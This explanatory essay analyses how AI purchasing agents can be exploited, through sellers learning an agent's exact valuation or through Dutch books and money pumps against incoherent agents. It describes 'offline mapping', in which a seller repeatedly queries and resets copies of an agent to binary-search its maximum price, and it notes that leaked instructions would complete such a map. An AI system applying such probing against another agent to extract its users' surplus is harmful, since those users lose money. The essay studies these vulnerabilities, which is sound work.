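# Known Valuations and Incoherence as Sources of an AI Agent's Exploitability

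## What does it mean to exploit an agent, and what is offline mapping?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts for a user by searching, bargaining and sometimes paying. A trading partner can take money from such an agent in two ways. If the agent's prices or preferences contradict one another, the partner can offer it a series of deals that are individually acceptable to it but together leave it poorer whatever happens. Even if the agent is consistent, a seller who knows the most it will pay can ask for that amount.

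Decision theorists have long offered consistency as the defence against exploitation. It protects an agent from a rigged series of deals, but not from a seller who knows the most the agent will pay. A perfectly consistent buyer can pay its top price every time without breaking any rule of rationality, and end up no better off than if it had bought nothing. Consistency is therefore only part of an agent's protection, and how large a part depends on what counts as exploitation and how much the other side can find out beforehand.

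Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots now make purchases, as well as browse the web and send email. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through the payment service ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

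### A sale in numbers

Suppose a seller has one item that costs 40 to supply. The seller does not know what any particular buyer would pay, but believes that buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 120. The buyer is an AI agent with a valuation of 100.

A valuation, or willingness to pay, is the highest price at which a buyer would still rather buy than not. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, describe it as the seller's central unknown because it caps what the seller can earn from that buyer. The gain from trade is the valuation minus the seller's cost, here 100 − 40 = 60. At any price p between 40 and 100, the buyer's surplus is 100 − p and the seller's profit is p − 40. These add up to 60, so raising the price within this range only moves money from the buyer to the seller. At a price of 70, each side gets 30.

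The no-trade position is what the agent has if it accepts no offer. Here that is its starting money, which can be set at zero so that surplus measures the agent's gain over that position.

The running example assumes that the agent's valuation of 100 is also what the item is worth to the user. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an agent's choices may reflect its user's preferences imperfectly. If the agent values the item at 100 but it is worth only 80 to the user, a purchase at 90 is a gain of 10 by the agent's valuation and a loss of 10 for the user.

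Nothing so far involves coherence, a condition on how an agent's judgments fit together. An agent is coherent if its probabilities obey the probability axioms and a single utility function can represent its preferences. The axioms say that no probability is below 0 or above 1, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a score, and it represents the agent's preferences if the agent always picks the available option with the highest score, or the highest average score when chance is involved.

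For bets, the counterpart of a valuation is the betting quotient, which is the price an agent considers fair divided by the prize. An agent that considers 30 cents fair for a ticket paying a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a betting quotient of 0.3 for rain, and coherence requires 0.7 for no rain. Quotients that break the axioms expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose it money in every outcome. Circular preferences expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that returns it to its starting goods with less money.

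Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model satisfying every coherence axiom acts on some well-defined probabilities and utilities, but both could be terrible. A coherent agent's valuation also need not be secret. An agent that always buys at 100 and refuses at 101 is coherent, but its regularity makes it easy to price against. In the pricing model of *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026), a seller who infers a buyer's valuation from the purchase of another buyer with the same taste charges exactly that valuation.

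### Three measures of loss

Has an agent that pays 100 been exploited? That depends on what its result is compared with, and there are three natural comparisons.

By the no-trade measure, an agent has lost if it ends up worse off than if it had not traded. Because anyone can lose a bet through bad luck, a betting loss counts only if it occurs in every outcome. Andrews uses "exploitable" in this sense, for probabilities that let an adversary combine bets into a guaranteed profit. Coherence protects against this kind of loss. Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that no set of bets guarantees a loss if the betting quotients obey the probability axioms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). The same entry adds that an incoherent agent can also avoid the loss by refusing to bet.

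Under the **share measure**, an agent has lost if it receives only a small part of the gain from trade. Moral philosophers discuss this case as exploitation that benefits both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than without the water but worse off than under a fair deal.

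A fair deal is harder to define. One candidate is an equal split, which in the running example means a price of 70. John Locke preferred the going market price. He thought a merchant may charge whatever the local market bears, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. By that standard, the agent's complaint is that other buyers paid less. An unequal split may not explain every case of exploitation, according to the encyclopedia. The agent's share can still be computed without deciding what is fair, and at a price of 100 it is 0 out of 60.

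**The better-rule measure.** An acceptance rule determines which prices an agent accepts. The obvious rule is "buy whenever the price is no higher than the valuation", and another is "refuse anything above 70". An agent has lost on this measure if another rule would have left it with more against the same seller, so the loss depends on how the seller would have reacted. The agent that paid 100 gave up a surplus of 30 if the seller would have come down to 70 rather than lose the sale, but nothing if the seller would have walked away.

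The table applies the three measures to the running example. In the last row, the agent buys the item at 100 and sells it back to the same seller at 90, which is a small money pump.

| What the agent does | Result against no trade | Share of the gain of 60 | Shortfall against "refuse above 70", if the seller would come down to 70 | The same, if the seller would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 80 | +20 | One third | 10 | None (refusing would forfeit 20) |
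| Pays 100 | 0 | Nothing | 30 | 0 |
| Buys at 100, sells back at 90 | −10 | No gain is left to share | 40 | 10 |

In the middle row, the statement "a coherent agent cannot be exploited" is true on the no-trade measure and false on the share measure. On the better-rule measure, it depends on the seller. Writers who use the word "exploited" often have only one of these measures in mind. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* calls an agent exploited only if its choice is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none, and someone else keeps the difference. A buyer who pays 100 because the only alternative is to go without is not exploited in this sense, since both options are worth zero to the buyer.

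Game theorists measure exploitability numerically. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a strategy's exploitability as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game, which is what the adversary would get if both sides played equilibrium strategies. This is close to the better-rule measure, because it measures how much more the agent can lose by not playing its safest strategy. It suits contests in which one side's winnings are the other's losses. A sale is only partly like that, because a refusal costs both sides the 60.

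The choice between the no-trade baseline and the fair-deal baseline matters a great deal to somebody designing an agent, because a repair that works on one measure can do nothing on another, or even make things worse. The encyclopedia's entry on exploitation suggests, though, that the choice makes little difference to the final moral verdict.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how that might happen. Two simulated sellers offered subscriptions, each choosing a monthly markup and a simpler or more confusing way of stating its fees, and a language model bought from one of them or from neither. On a fixed menu of offers, the model picked a best offer 84.00% of the time with a calculator and 68.57% of the time when shown verified totals. Ning then worked out which offers would be profitable for the sellers, given the mistakes each version of the buyer made.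 Once the sellers had adapted, the more accurate buyer did worse. The lowest consumer surplus consistent with the sellers' incentives was 32.92 for the buyer with the calculator and 53.06 for the buyer with verified totals.

That reversal did not hold consistently when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the sellers' problem again; the difference ranged from −13.32 to 33.77. The design still shows why a buyer's score on fixed offers cannot substitute for its result against sellers who respond to it.

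### Offline mapping

To learn what a human customer will pay, a shop has to try prices in real encounters, where each trial risks a sale and the customer remembers it. But one can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory and sometimes read its source code, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. In offline mapping, a would-be trading partner uses these possibilities before a deal, querying copies of the agent to learn how it will respond when the transaction is real.

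A seller with a full copy of the agent in the running example can offer the copy a price of 60, halfway between 0 and 120, which it accepts. The seller then resets the copy, erasing its memory of the offer, and offers 90, which it also accepts. After another reset, the seller offers 105, which the copy refuses. Each answer halves the range in which the valuation can lie, so seven offers narrow a range of 120 units to less than one.

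A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so mapping it takes more queries, but the method is the same. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses a tester who runs an agent repeatedly in simulation and deploys it only if it never misbehaves. If the agent has any fixed chance of misbehaving on each run, its probability of passing falls exponentially with the number of runs. The same calculation applies to a seller looking for a weakness. A lapse that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 0.5% chance of staying hidden through fifty runs.

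Queries of this kind can expose inconsistencies as well as valuations. Andrews proposes testing models for coherence with large batches of invented choice problems, which would exhaust human subjects but take a language model little compute to answer. The proposed score for incoherent probabilities is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make from the model's answers. Andrews intends the score for evaluation and training, but anyone who computes it also learns which bets would earn that profit.

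Game theorists usually assume that running a simulation costs something and that the simulated agent either does not learn it has been simulated or cannot react, as in Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Being simulated can also benefit the agent's side. In the paper's main example, a saver considers entrusting $100,000 to a company's AI, which the company might have instructed to steal it. The saver walks away if there is no way to check, but if the saver can pay $7,000 to test the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the saver expects to gain $16,250 and the company $25,000. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, however, only the simulator benefits, and haggling over how to divide a fixed 60 is much closer to that case.

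Something like offline mapping already exists in research on shopping agents. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had models choose among eight products under one generic prompt. In 500 scenarios per product category, they shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and labels to estimate how much each feature affected each model's choices. They also had a seller-side AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to these buyers, and a single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are long superseded, and the study mapped choices among products rather than the most an agent would pay. It also showed that a model update can make a map outdated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5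 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row.

The obstacle for an outsider is that a deployed agent's behavior depends on more than its model. According to Kovarik and colleagues, a language model's output is determined by its architecture and weights, the initial prompt, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Outsiders can often query the underlying model through a public service, but they normally cannot see the instructions that the operator and the user have added. Alavi and Nozari distinguish two forms these instructions may take when somebody delegates a purchase. They may describe the consumer without giving a sum, or they may state a budget and tell the agent to keep it confidential.

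An exploiter could probably learn different things from the two layers. A valuation of 100 for this item on this day comes from the user, so querying the bare model won't reveal it. Habits such as a preference for top-row products, or probabilities that don't add up, can come from the model and recur across many users. The division isn't clean, because instructions also alter habits. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Wen found that giving models expert roles made their choices substantially less consistent.

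Much of a Dot may be out of reach of offline mapping. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that learn what matters to their user, so the private layer grows with use. Forlini reports that OpenAI also routes a Dot's tasks to different underlying models, which leaves an outsider unsure which one to query. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes purchases that need approval from the user, whom nobody can copy or reset.

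A complete map therefore requires both the model and the instructions. The company that runs the agent has both, and so would anyone who got the instructions through a leak. A seller with both could narrow the agent's possible valuations from a range of 0 to 120 to exactly 100.

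## How does a seller who knows a coherent buyer's valuation take the whole gain from trade?

A seller who knows that the agent values the item at 100 can charge exactly that and refuse to negotiate. Buying and going without are then equally good for the agent, and if it buys, the seller takes the whole gain of 60. At 99.99, the agent would strictly prefer to buy. Economists use the term "first-degree price discrimination" for charging each buyer their exact valuation.

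The term comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who distinguished three degrees of price discrimination in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Under first-degree discrimination, a monopolist charges a separate price for each unit, the most anyone would pay for it. Under second-degree discrimination, the monopolist has only a few prices and sells each unit at the highest one its buyer would accept. Under third-degree discrimination, the monopolist sorts customers into groups by a visible trait and sets a price for each group, as cinemas do with children and pensioners.

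Pigou thought that only group pricing occurred in real life. He argued that bargaining separately with every customer would cost a great deal and could lead to error and bribery. Resale is another obstacle, since a customer who pays 60 could sell to one who would otherwise pay 100.

Pigou also set haggling aside. Strictly, he wrote, the price between a monopolist and a single buyer is indeterminate, but a large seller facing many small buyers loses so little from one refusal that it is useless for a buyer to hold out. The seller's price is then a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the seller needs in order to take the whole gain.

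### The posted price

A seller who cannot tell buyers apart has to post one price for everybody. In the running example, with a cost of 40 and valuations spread evenly from 0 to 120, a fraction (120 − p)/120 of buyers will buy at a price p between 40 and 120, and each sale earns p − 40. The expected profit per buyer is therefore

(p − 40)(120 − p)/120.

This expression is zero at p = 40 and p = 120 and largest halfway between them, so the seller posts a price of 80. One buyer in three accepts, and the seller's average profit is 40/3, or about 13.33, per buyer. The agent with a valuation of 100 pays 80 and keeps a gain of 20.

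If the seller learns every valuation, the agent pays 100 and keeps no surplus, and the seller's profit on that sale rises from 40 to 60. A buyer with a valuation of 60, who did not buy at the posted price, can now buy at 60. That buyer also gets no surplus, so is no better or worse off than before.

Two thirds of buyers value the item above its cost, by 40 on average, so the expected gain from trade is 26.67 per buyer. Under the posted price, the seller gets 13.33 of this and buyers get 6.67. The other 6.67 is lost because buyers with valuations between 40 and 80 don't buy, even though they value the item above its cost. A seller who knows each buyer's valuation makes those sales too and takes all 26.67. Half of the extra profit comes from the new sales and half from charging more to buyers who would have bought at the posted price.

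Economists can call first-degree discrimination efficient because it eliminates the waste, though it also eliminates the buyers' surplus. Pigou concluded that, in the simplest cases, a monopolist who discriminates this way would always find it profitable to produce the ideal output. With constant costs, national income would be the same as under competition, but distributed very differently.

### Information rent

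The 20 that the agent keeps at the posted price is an information rent, the surplus a buyer has because the seller does not know the buyer's valuation. The agent does not need to be clever to get it. The seller would like to charge the agent more, but a higher posted price would drive away buyers with valuations just above 80. The size of the rent therefore depends on which other buyers the seller might face. If the seller knew that every buyer had a valuation of at least 90, the agent would pay 90 and keep 10.

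Offline mapping removes this protection by separating the agent from the other buyers. The table continues the earlier example of a seller who makes seven offers to a copy. The fourth column shows the most profitable price for the real sale if the seller stopped querying at that point.

| Offer to the copy | Answer | Range left for the valuation | Best price for the real sale | Agent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
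| None yet | | 0 to 120 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | Accepts | 60 to 120 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | Accepts | 90 to 120 | 90 | 10 |
| 105 | Refuses | 90 to 105 | 90 | 10 |
| 97.50 | Accepts | 97.50 to 105 | 97.50 | 2.50 |
| 101.25 | Refuses | 97.50 to 101.25 | 97.50 | 2.50 |
| 99.38 | Accepts | 99.38 to 101.25 | 99.38 | 0.62 |
| 100.31 | Refuses | 99.38 to 100.31 | 99.38 | 0.62 |

The first answer costs the agent nothing, because the seller would have charged 80 anyway. From the second answer on, the seller's best price is the bottom of the remaining range, so each acceptance raises it and each refusal leaves it unchanged.

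The seller aims low because pricing slightly too high loses far more than pricing slightly too low. Against a valuation of 100, a price of 99 gives up 1 of profit, while a price of 101 loses the whole profit of 60. Market Subwiki's *First-degree price discrimination* notes that an overestimate prevents a sale that would have benefited both sides, whereas an underestimate only reduces the seller's share. An agent facing a well-informed but slightly uncertain seller can therefore expect to keep roughly the seller's margin of error. If the seller knows only that the valuation lies between 90 and 110, with every value equally likely, the best price is 90 and the agent keeps 10.

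The seller should be more cautious when more profit is at stake. Suppose the item cost 95 instead of 40, and the seller had the same estimate of 90 to 110. The best price would then be 102.50, halfway between 95 and 110. The agent would refuse it, and the two sides would lose a gain of 5. The buyer therefore benefits most from the seller's uncertainty about its valuation when the item is cheap to supply, as a software subscription usually is, because each refusal then costs the seller nearly the whole price.

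### Several units and the all-or-nothing bundle

If the buyer wants one item, the seller can take the whole gain with a single price. But for something bought in quantity, such as computing time, a price per unit leaves the buyer a surplus even if the seller knows the buyer's demand exactly.

Suppose a buyer who already has q units would pay 10 − q per unit for slightly more, and each unit costs the seller 2. At a price of p per unit, the buyer buys 10 − p units, the point at which another unit is worth only p. The seller's profit is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is largest at a price of 6. At that price, the buyer buys 4 units, the seller makes a profit of 16, and the buyer keeps a surplus of 8 because the earlier units were worth more than 6.

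A seller who knows the demand can do better by choosing the quantity as well as the price. The gain from trade is greatest at the quantity where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs to supply. This happens when 10 − q = 2, at 8 units. The first unit is worth about 10 to the buyer and the last about 2, an average of 6, so all 8 are worth 48. The seller offers 8 units for 48 and will sell no other quantity. After costs of 16, the seller's profit is 32, and the buyer gains nothing.

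The average price in the bundle is still 6 per unit. A buyer free to choose a quantity at that price would stop at 4, since every later unit is worth less than 6. With the bundle, the buyer can't choose the quantity, so the loss on the later units cancels the surplus on the early ones.

Pigou described the same method using a packet of a hundred units. A buyer might pay only a shilling for the hundredth unit but would give 300 shillings for all hundred rather than have none, so the monopolist sells only packets of a hundred, at 300 shillings each. Pigou thought the method was only of academic interest, because one packet can suit all customers only if their demands are nearly identical. His objection does not apply to a seller who can learn each buyer's valuation and make up a different packet for each.

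### Why a coherent agent cannot fall below its no-trade position

However much the seller knows, these methods cannot leave a coherent agent worse off, by its own lights, than if it had refused everything. Let u be the agent's utility function and x₀ its holdings of goods and money at the start. Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be its holdings after each trade it accepts. Refusing an offer leaves its holdings as they are. The agent accepts a trade only if the result is at least as good as refusing, so

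u(x₁) ≥ u(x₀), u(x₂) ≥ u(x₁), …, u(xₙ) ≥ u(xₙ₋₁).

Together, these inequalities give u(xₙ) ≥ u(x₀), so the agent's final holdings are at least as good as its starting ones, whatever the number and order of the offers. The argument doesn't depend on what the seller knows, so even a better-informed seller cannot leave the agent worse off than it started.

If utility is measured in money, the coherent agent's surplus and the seller's profit add up to the gain from trade. Since the agent's surplus cannot be negative, the seller's profit cannot exceed that gain, which is 60 in the running example. The agent that buys at 100 and sells back at 90 has no such protection, because the seller can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money.

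The proof assumes that the agent's utility function stays the same throughout. If the agent's valuation drops from 100 to 90 between a purchase and a resale, it can lose 10 through two trades that each looked acceptable at the time. The proof also assumes that refusing an offer leaves the agent no worse off than before. If a supplier can respond to a refusal by cutting off a service the agent already relies on, the agent may accept a trade that leaves it worse off than it was before the offer.

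When the agent is unsure what it is buying, u has to be an average over the possible outcomes. The agent may then end up poorer through bad luck, even though no trade it accepted was a bad bet at the time. In *Lemonade from Lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2023) study markets in which the seller may know more than the buyer about what the item is worth to the buyer. Even there, the buyer can secure an expected payoff of zero by not buying.

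The floor holds only for the party whose preferences the utility function represents, so a user can still end up below it if the agent has misjudged that user's preferences.

### What partial knowledge does

A seller who learns a little about buyers' valuations can make some buyers better off and no one worse off. Suppose the seller learns only whether each buyer's valuation is above or below 80. For buyers above 80, the best price is still 80, so the agent with a valuation of 100 pays the same as before. For buyers below 80, the best price falls to 60, halfway between the cost and 80. Buyers with valuations between 60 and 80, who previously didn't buy, now do and gain up to 20 each.

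Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out which buyer gains and seller profits are possible when buyers are sorted into groups and a monopolist sets one price for each group. Three limits are obvious. Buyers cannot get less than zero, since they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot get less than the profit from charging everyone the same price, since the seller can ignore the sorting. Together they cannot get more than the full gain from trade. The paper's main result is that these are the only limits, so every combination of buyer gain and seller profit within them can be reached by some way of sorting buyers.

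The table applies this to the running example, in amounts per buyer.

| What the seller knows | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Wasted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range of valuations | 13.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Whether the valuation is above or below 80 | 16.67 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| The best possible sorting for buyers | 13.33 | 13.33 | 0 |
| The worst possible sorting for buyers and seller together | 13.33 | 0 | 13.33 |
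| Every valuation exactly | 26.67 | 0 | 0 |

The best sorting for buyers puts in each group some buyers with one low valuation and just enough buyers with higher valuations to make the seller indifferent between charging the low price and charging 80. If the seller charges the low price in every group, every worthwhile sale takes place and the seller earns no more than before. An agent with a valuation of 100 might be in a group that pays 50 or in one that pays 80. Bergemann and colleagues point out that buyers with the same valuation have to go into different groups at random, so buyers would still have a reason to conceal or misreport what they would pay.

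This result is of little help to an agent whose valuation a seller already knows. Sorting buyers in ways that favour them requires someone who controls the information and wants buyers to do well. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that releases its data in this way, perhaps under pressure from a regulator, and they note that a company selling the data would want to sell as much as possible. A seller who has queried a copy of the agent knows its exact valuation and would lose money by setting a price from less precise information.

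### How close sellers have come with human customers

In the running example, full knowledge doubles the seller's profit. Studies of human customers have found much smaller gains, because the sellers had to infer valuations from other facts about the customers.

Shiller (2020) estimated that basing each customer's price on their web-browsing history would have raised Netflix's profits from its DVD-by-mail service in 2006 by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for demographic facts alone. The data, described in an earlier version, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2016), covered 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. A machine-learning model predicted from these visits who would subscribe at Netflix's actual prices, and Shiller then calculated what personalized prices would have earned.

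Netflix never charged those prices, so the percentages are results of a simulation. Its real prices hardly varied, so Shiller could not directly observe how customers would respond to different ones and inferred this by assuming that Netflix had already chosen its prices well. Customers would struggle to guess some of the browsing habits that predicted a willingness to pay more, such as visiting Wikipedia and Amazon. In the 2016 version, some customers would have paid nearly double what others would for the same product.

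Real customers faced individual prices in Dubé and Misra (2022), *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. The seller was ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants, and the customers were small firms signing up for the first time. In a first experiment in 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 firms one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Dubé and Misra used the firms' responses and their registration answers, such as their location and the benefits they offered, to estimate how much different kinds of firm would pay.

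Their model put the best single price at $327 a month, against the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging. It predicted that individual prices, which ran from $126 to $6,292, would earn 19% more than the best single price. A second experiment tested individual prices capped at $499 on new customers. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price of $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $41.59 with individual prices.

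Most of the improvement thus came from raising a price that had been far too low, which required no knowledge of individual buyers. Individual pricing brought in about 10% more revenue than charging everyone $249, and the evidence for that difference was only suggestive (p = 0.069). The experiment did not directly test the predicted 19%, because $249 was below the model's best single price and the cap ruled out the highest individual prices.

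Dubé and Misra also checked whether any realistic sorting would have helped buyers, as Bergemann and colleagues showed to be possible. They simulated 62 ways of setting prices from different combinations of the registration answers. All 62 left customers as a group with less surplus than the best single price did. When the seller used all the answers and had no price cap, customers' total surplus fell by 25%, although 63% of them would have paid less than $327. But more data did not always hurt customers, so some rules restricting what the seller could use would have left them worse off.

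The closest comparison to the running example is a seller who knows every valuation exactly. Dubé and Misra estimate that pricing on all the registration answers would have earned only 30% of what such a seller could make. Part of each customer's decision was unrelated to anything on the form. Longer records would not entirely remove the problem, since shoppers switch brands unpredictably even when researchers have followed their purchases in detail.

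A seller can't easily learn a person's valuation by trying a range of prices on them. Shiller notes that a customer who expects that buying at a high price will lead to more high prices will hold back, which can wipe out the seller's profit from the strategy. A copy of an AI agent won't hold back in this way unless its acceptance rule already allows for the possibility that the offer is a test.

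## How does an incoherent agent come to accept a sure loss?

An incoherent agent accepts a sure loss through a series of deals, each of which it finds acceptable. The proof that a coherent agent never falls below its no-trade position relies on measuring all its trades on a single utility scale. An incoherent agent has no such scale, so a series of trades that each look like an improvement can leave it worse off than when it started.

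### Two tickets on tomorrow's weather

Suppose one ticket pays 100 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 100 if it doesn't. An agent with a betting quotient of 0.6 for rain considers 60 a fair price for the first ticket. If its quotient for no rain is also 0.6, it considers 60 fair for the second. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for 120. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets back 100 and loses 20 whether or not it rains.

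| Weather | Rain ticket | No-rain ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +40 | −60 | −20 |
| No rain | −60 | +40 | −20 |

If both quotients were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. The agent would receive 80 and pay out 100, again losing 20. Even a small inconsistency can produce a sure loss, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an agent that values each side at 0.51 and pays $1.02 for a certain $1. If the agent accepts higher stakes, the bookmaker can make more from the same quotients. With tickets that pay $10,000, the agent loses $200.

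Three prices can also conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose rain and snow cannot both fall tomorrow, and the agent's quotients are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for snow and 0.4 for "rain or snow". Each ticket pays 100 if its event happens. The bookmaker sells the agent a rain ticket and a snow ticket for 50 in total, and buys a "rain or snow" ticket from it for 40. The agent must pay out on the third ticket whatever it collects on the first two, so it loses 10 in any weather.

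### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's betting quotients break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. The rain and snow bets illustrate the proof for the addition axiom, and the bookmaker reverses them if the combined ticket is overpriced rather than underpriced. If the agent's quotient for a certainty is 0.9, the bookmaker pays it 90 for a ticket that is sure to pay 100. If the agent has a negative quotient, it will pay the bookmaker to take a ticket and may then have to pay out on that ticket as well.

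The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger of a sure loss in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem in 1937. Ramsey thought that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he considered absurd.

*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012) gives an example of how an incoherent agent could accept a sure loss. The agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, but 0.8 to "the second or the third". A deal pays the agent 3 on the first outcome and costs it 1 on either of the others. When all three outcomes are listed, the agent values the deal at 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and accepts. When the last two are merged, it values the deal at 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and refuses. A trader who controls the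 wording could sell the agent the deal with three outcomes listed and take it back with two listed, charging a fee of 0.1 each time, so the agent would lose money whichever outcome happened.

Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse of the theorem, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose betting quotients obey the probability axioms. Without this result, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might face the same threat. The result doesn't cover an agent that is coherent today but changes its quotients badly tomorrow.

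### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker needs no opinion about the weather, since the profit is 20 either way. But the bookmaker must know the agent's quotients, or at least whether they are too high or too low. Someone who wrongly thought the agent's prices were too low would buy both tickets from it for 120 and collect only 100. Exploiting the agent's incoherence therefore requires knowledge of the agent, just as charging a buyer its exact valuation does.

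Some Dutch books also require the bookmaker to know some logic or mathematics. An agent that is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem will sell a bet on it for less than the bet will pay out, but only a bookmaker who knows that the theorem has been proved can be sure of the profit.

Critics have long objected that the Dutch-book argument describes nobody's actual situation. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) reports their objection that there are no clever bookmakers who know a person's degrees of belief and can compel that person to bet. Offline mapping gives a bookmaker this knowledge about an AI agent. The bookmaker can offer a copy of the agent the rain ticket at 55 and then the no-rain ticket at 55. If the copy buys both, the bookmaker has found a sure profit of 10 in two queries without learning either quotient exactly. Making both offers without resetting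 the copy in between also shows whether buying the first ticket makes the agent less willing to buy the second.

Compulsion is another matter. The real agent still has to say yes.

### A cycle of swaps

A money pump exploits incoherent preferences instead of incoherent probabilities. Suppose the agent starts with A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to trade any of these items for one it prefers.

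| Swap | Agent holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up A for C | C | 1 |
| Gives up C for B | B | 2 |
| Gives up B for A | A | 3 |

The agent is back where it started, 3 poorer, and would pay for the first swap again. After a hundred rounds it has lost 300. No utility function could represent these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

The trader has to know the order of the cycle. If the trader offered the trades in reverse, each would give the agent an item it likes less than the one it gave up, and the trader would have to pay the agent to accept.

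### Will the agent take the bets?

The Dutch book theorem is a mathematical result, and drawing a conclusion about a real agent from it requires further premises. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) identifies two. The Domination Thesis holds that beliefs are irrational if they require choosing an option that is worse than another whatever happens. Ramsey's Thesis links beliefs to the bets an agent should accept. Someone who only wants the agent's money can ignore the Domination Thesis, because the agent loses the same amount whether or not its beliefs are irrational, but the link to betting matters a great deal. In its usual form, that link assumes that the agent accepts every bet it considers fair, will take either side, and judges each bet separately.

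The assumption that the agent accepts every fair bet is the easiest of these to drop. An agent may decline a bet with an expected gain of zero, but the bookmaker can give the agent a reason to buy by selling each weather ticket at 59 instead of 60, and still make 18.

Willingness to take either side of a bet matters more. An agent that buys tickets but never sells them is safe if its prices are too low. It also avoids the rain and snow book as described, which works only if the agent sells the combined ticket. But if it prices "neither rain nor snow" at 0.6, the bookmaker can sell it that ticket along with the separate rain and snow tickets, for 110 in total, and pay out exactly 100. Even an agent that both buys and sells may not do so at the same price, since a seller receives money now and pays later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Rowbottom.

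The weakest assumption is that the agent judges bets separately. The encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but not on both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more general version, known as the package principle objection, in which an agent that cares about the net result of all its transactions has no clear reason to make every bet in a losing set. After buying the rain ticket, such an agent would see that buying the other would bring its spending to 120 for a return of 100, so it would decline and be left with an ordinary gamble. To do this, it needs a record of its earlier bets and has to recognise that they are connected, which a bookmaker can make harder by spreading the offers over time.

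#### Sure gains

Hájek defines an agent as susceptible to a Dutch book if a set of bets that guarantees it a loss exists, whether or not anyone offers them. He pointed out that a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain, which he called a Czech book, exists too. An agent that considers 60 a fair price for each weather ticket should be as willing to sell at 60 as to buy. If somebody buys both tickets from it, it collects 120 and pays out 100. The possibility of a sure gain therefore seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

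Hájek's proposed solution was to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with betting quotients of 0.5 will then also take sure gains, for instance by buying both tickets at 40 each. Only an incoherent agent will take sure losses.

The symmetry between sure gains and sure losses gives an agent in a market little protection, because the other side chooses which bets to offer. According to the encyclopedia, if both sides are trying to maximise their winnings, an incoherent agent can make a sure gain only if the bookmaker makes a mistake. A bookmaker who has tried the bets on a copy of the agent is unlikely to make that mistake.

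#### Beliefs and prices

Hedden's objection goes deeper, since it questions whether incoherent beliefs lead to incoherent prices at all. Suppose the agent believes "rain" to degree 0.6 and "no rain" to degree 0.6. Buying the rain ticket at 60 wins it 40 if it rains and loses it 60 if not. Weighting each result by the agent's degree of belief gives 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12, so the agent should refuse. If P(A) is its degree of belief in A, the quotient at which a bet on A breaks even is

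P(A) / (P(A) + P(not A)),

which here is 0.5. The agent would pay at most 50 for each ticket, or 100 for the pair, and lose nothing.

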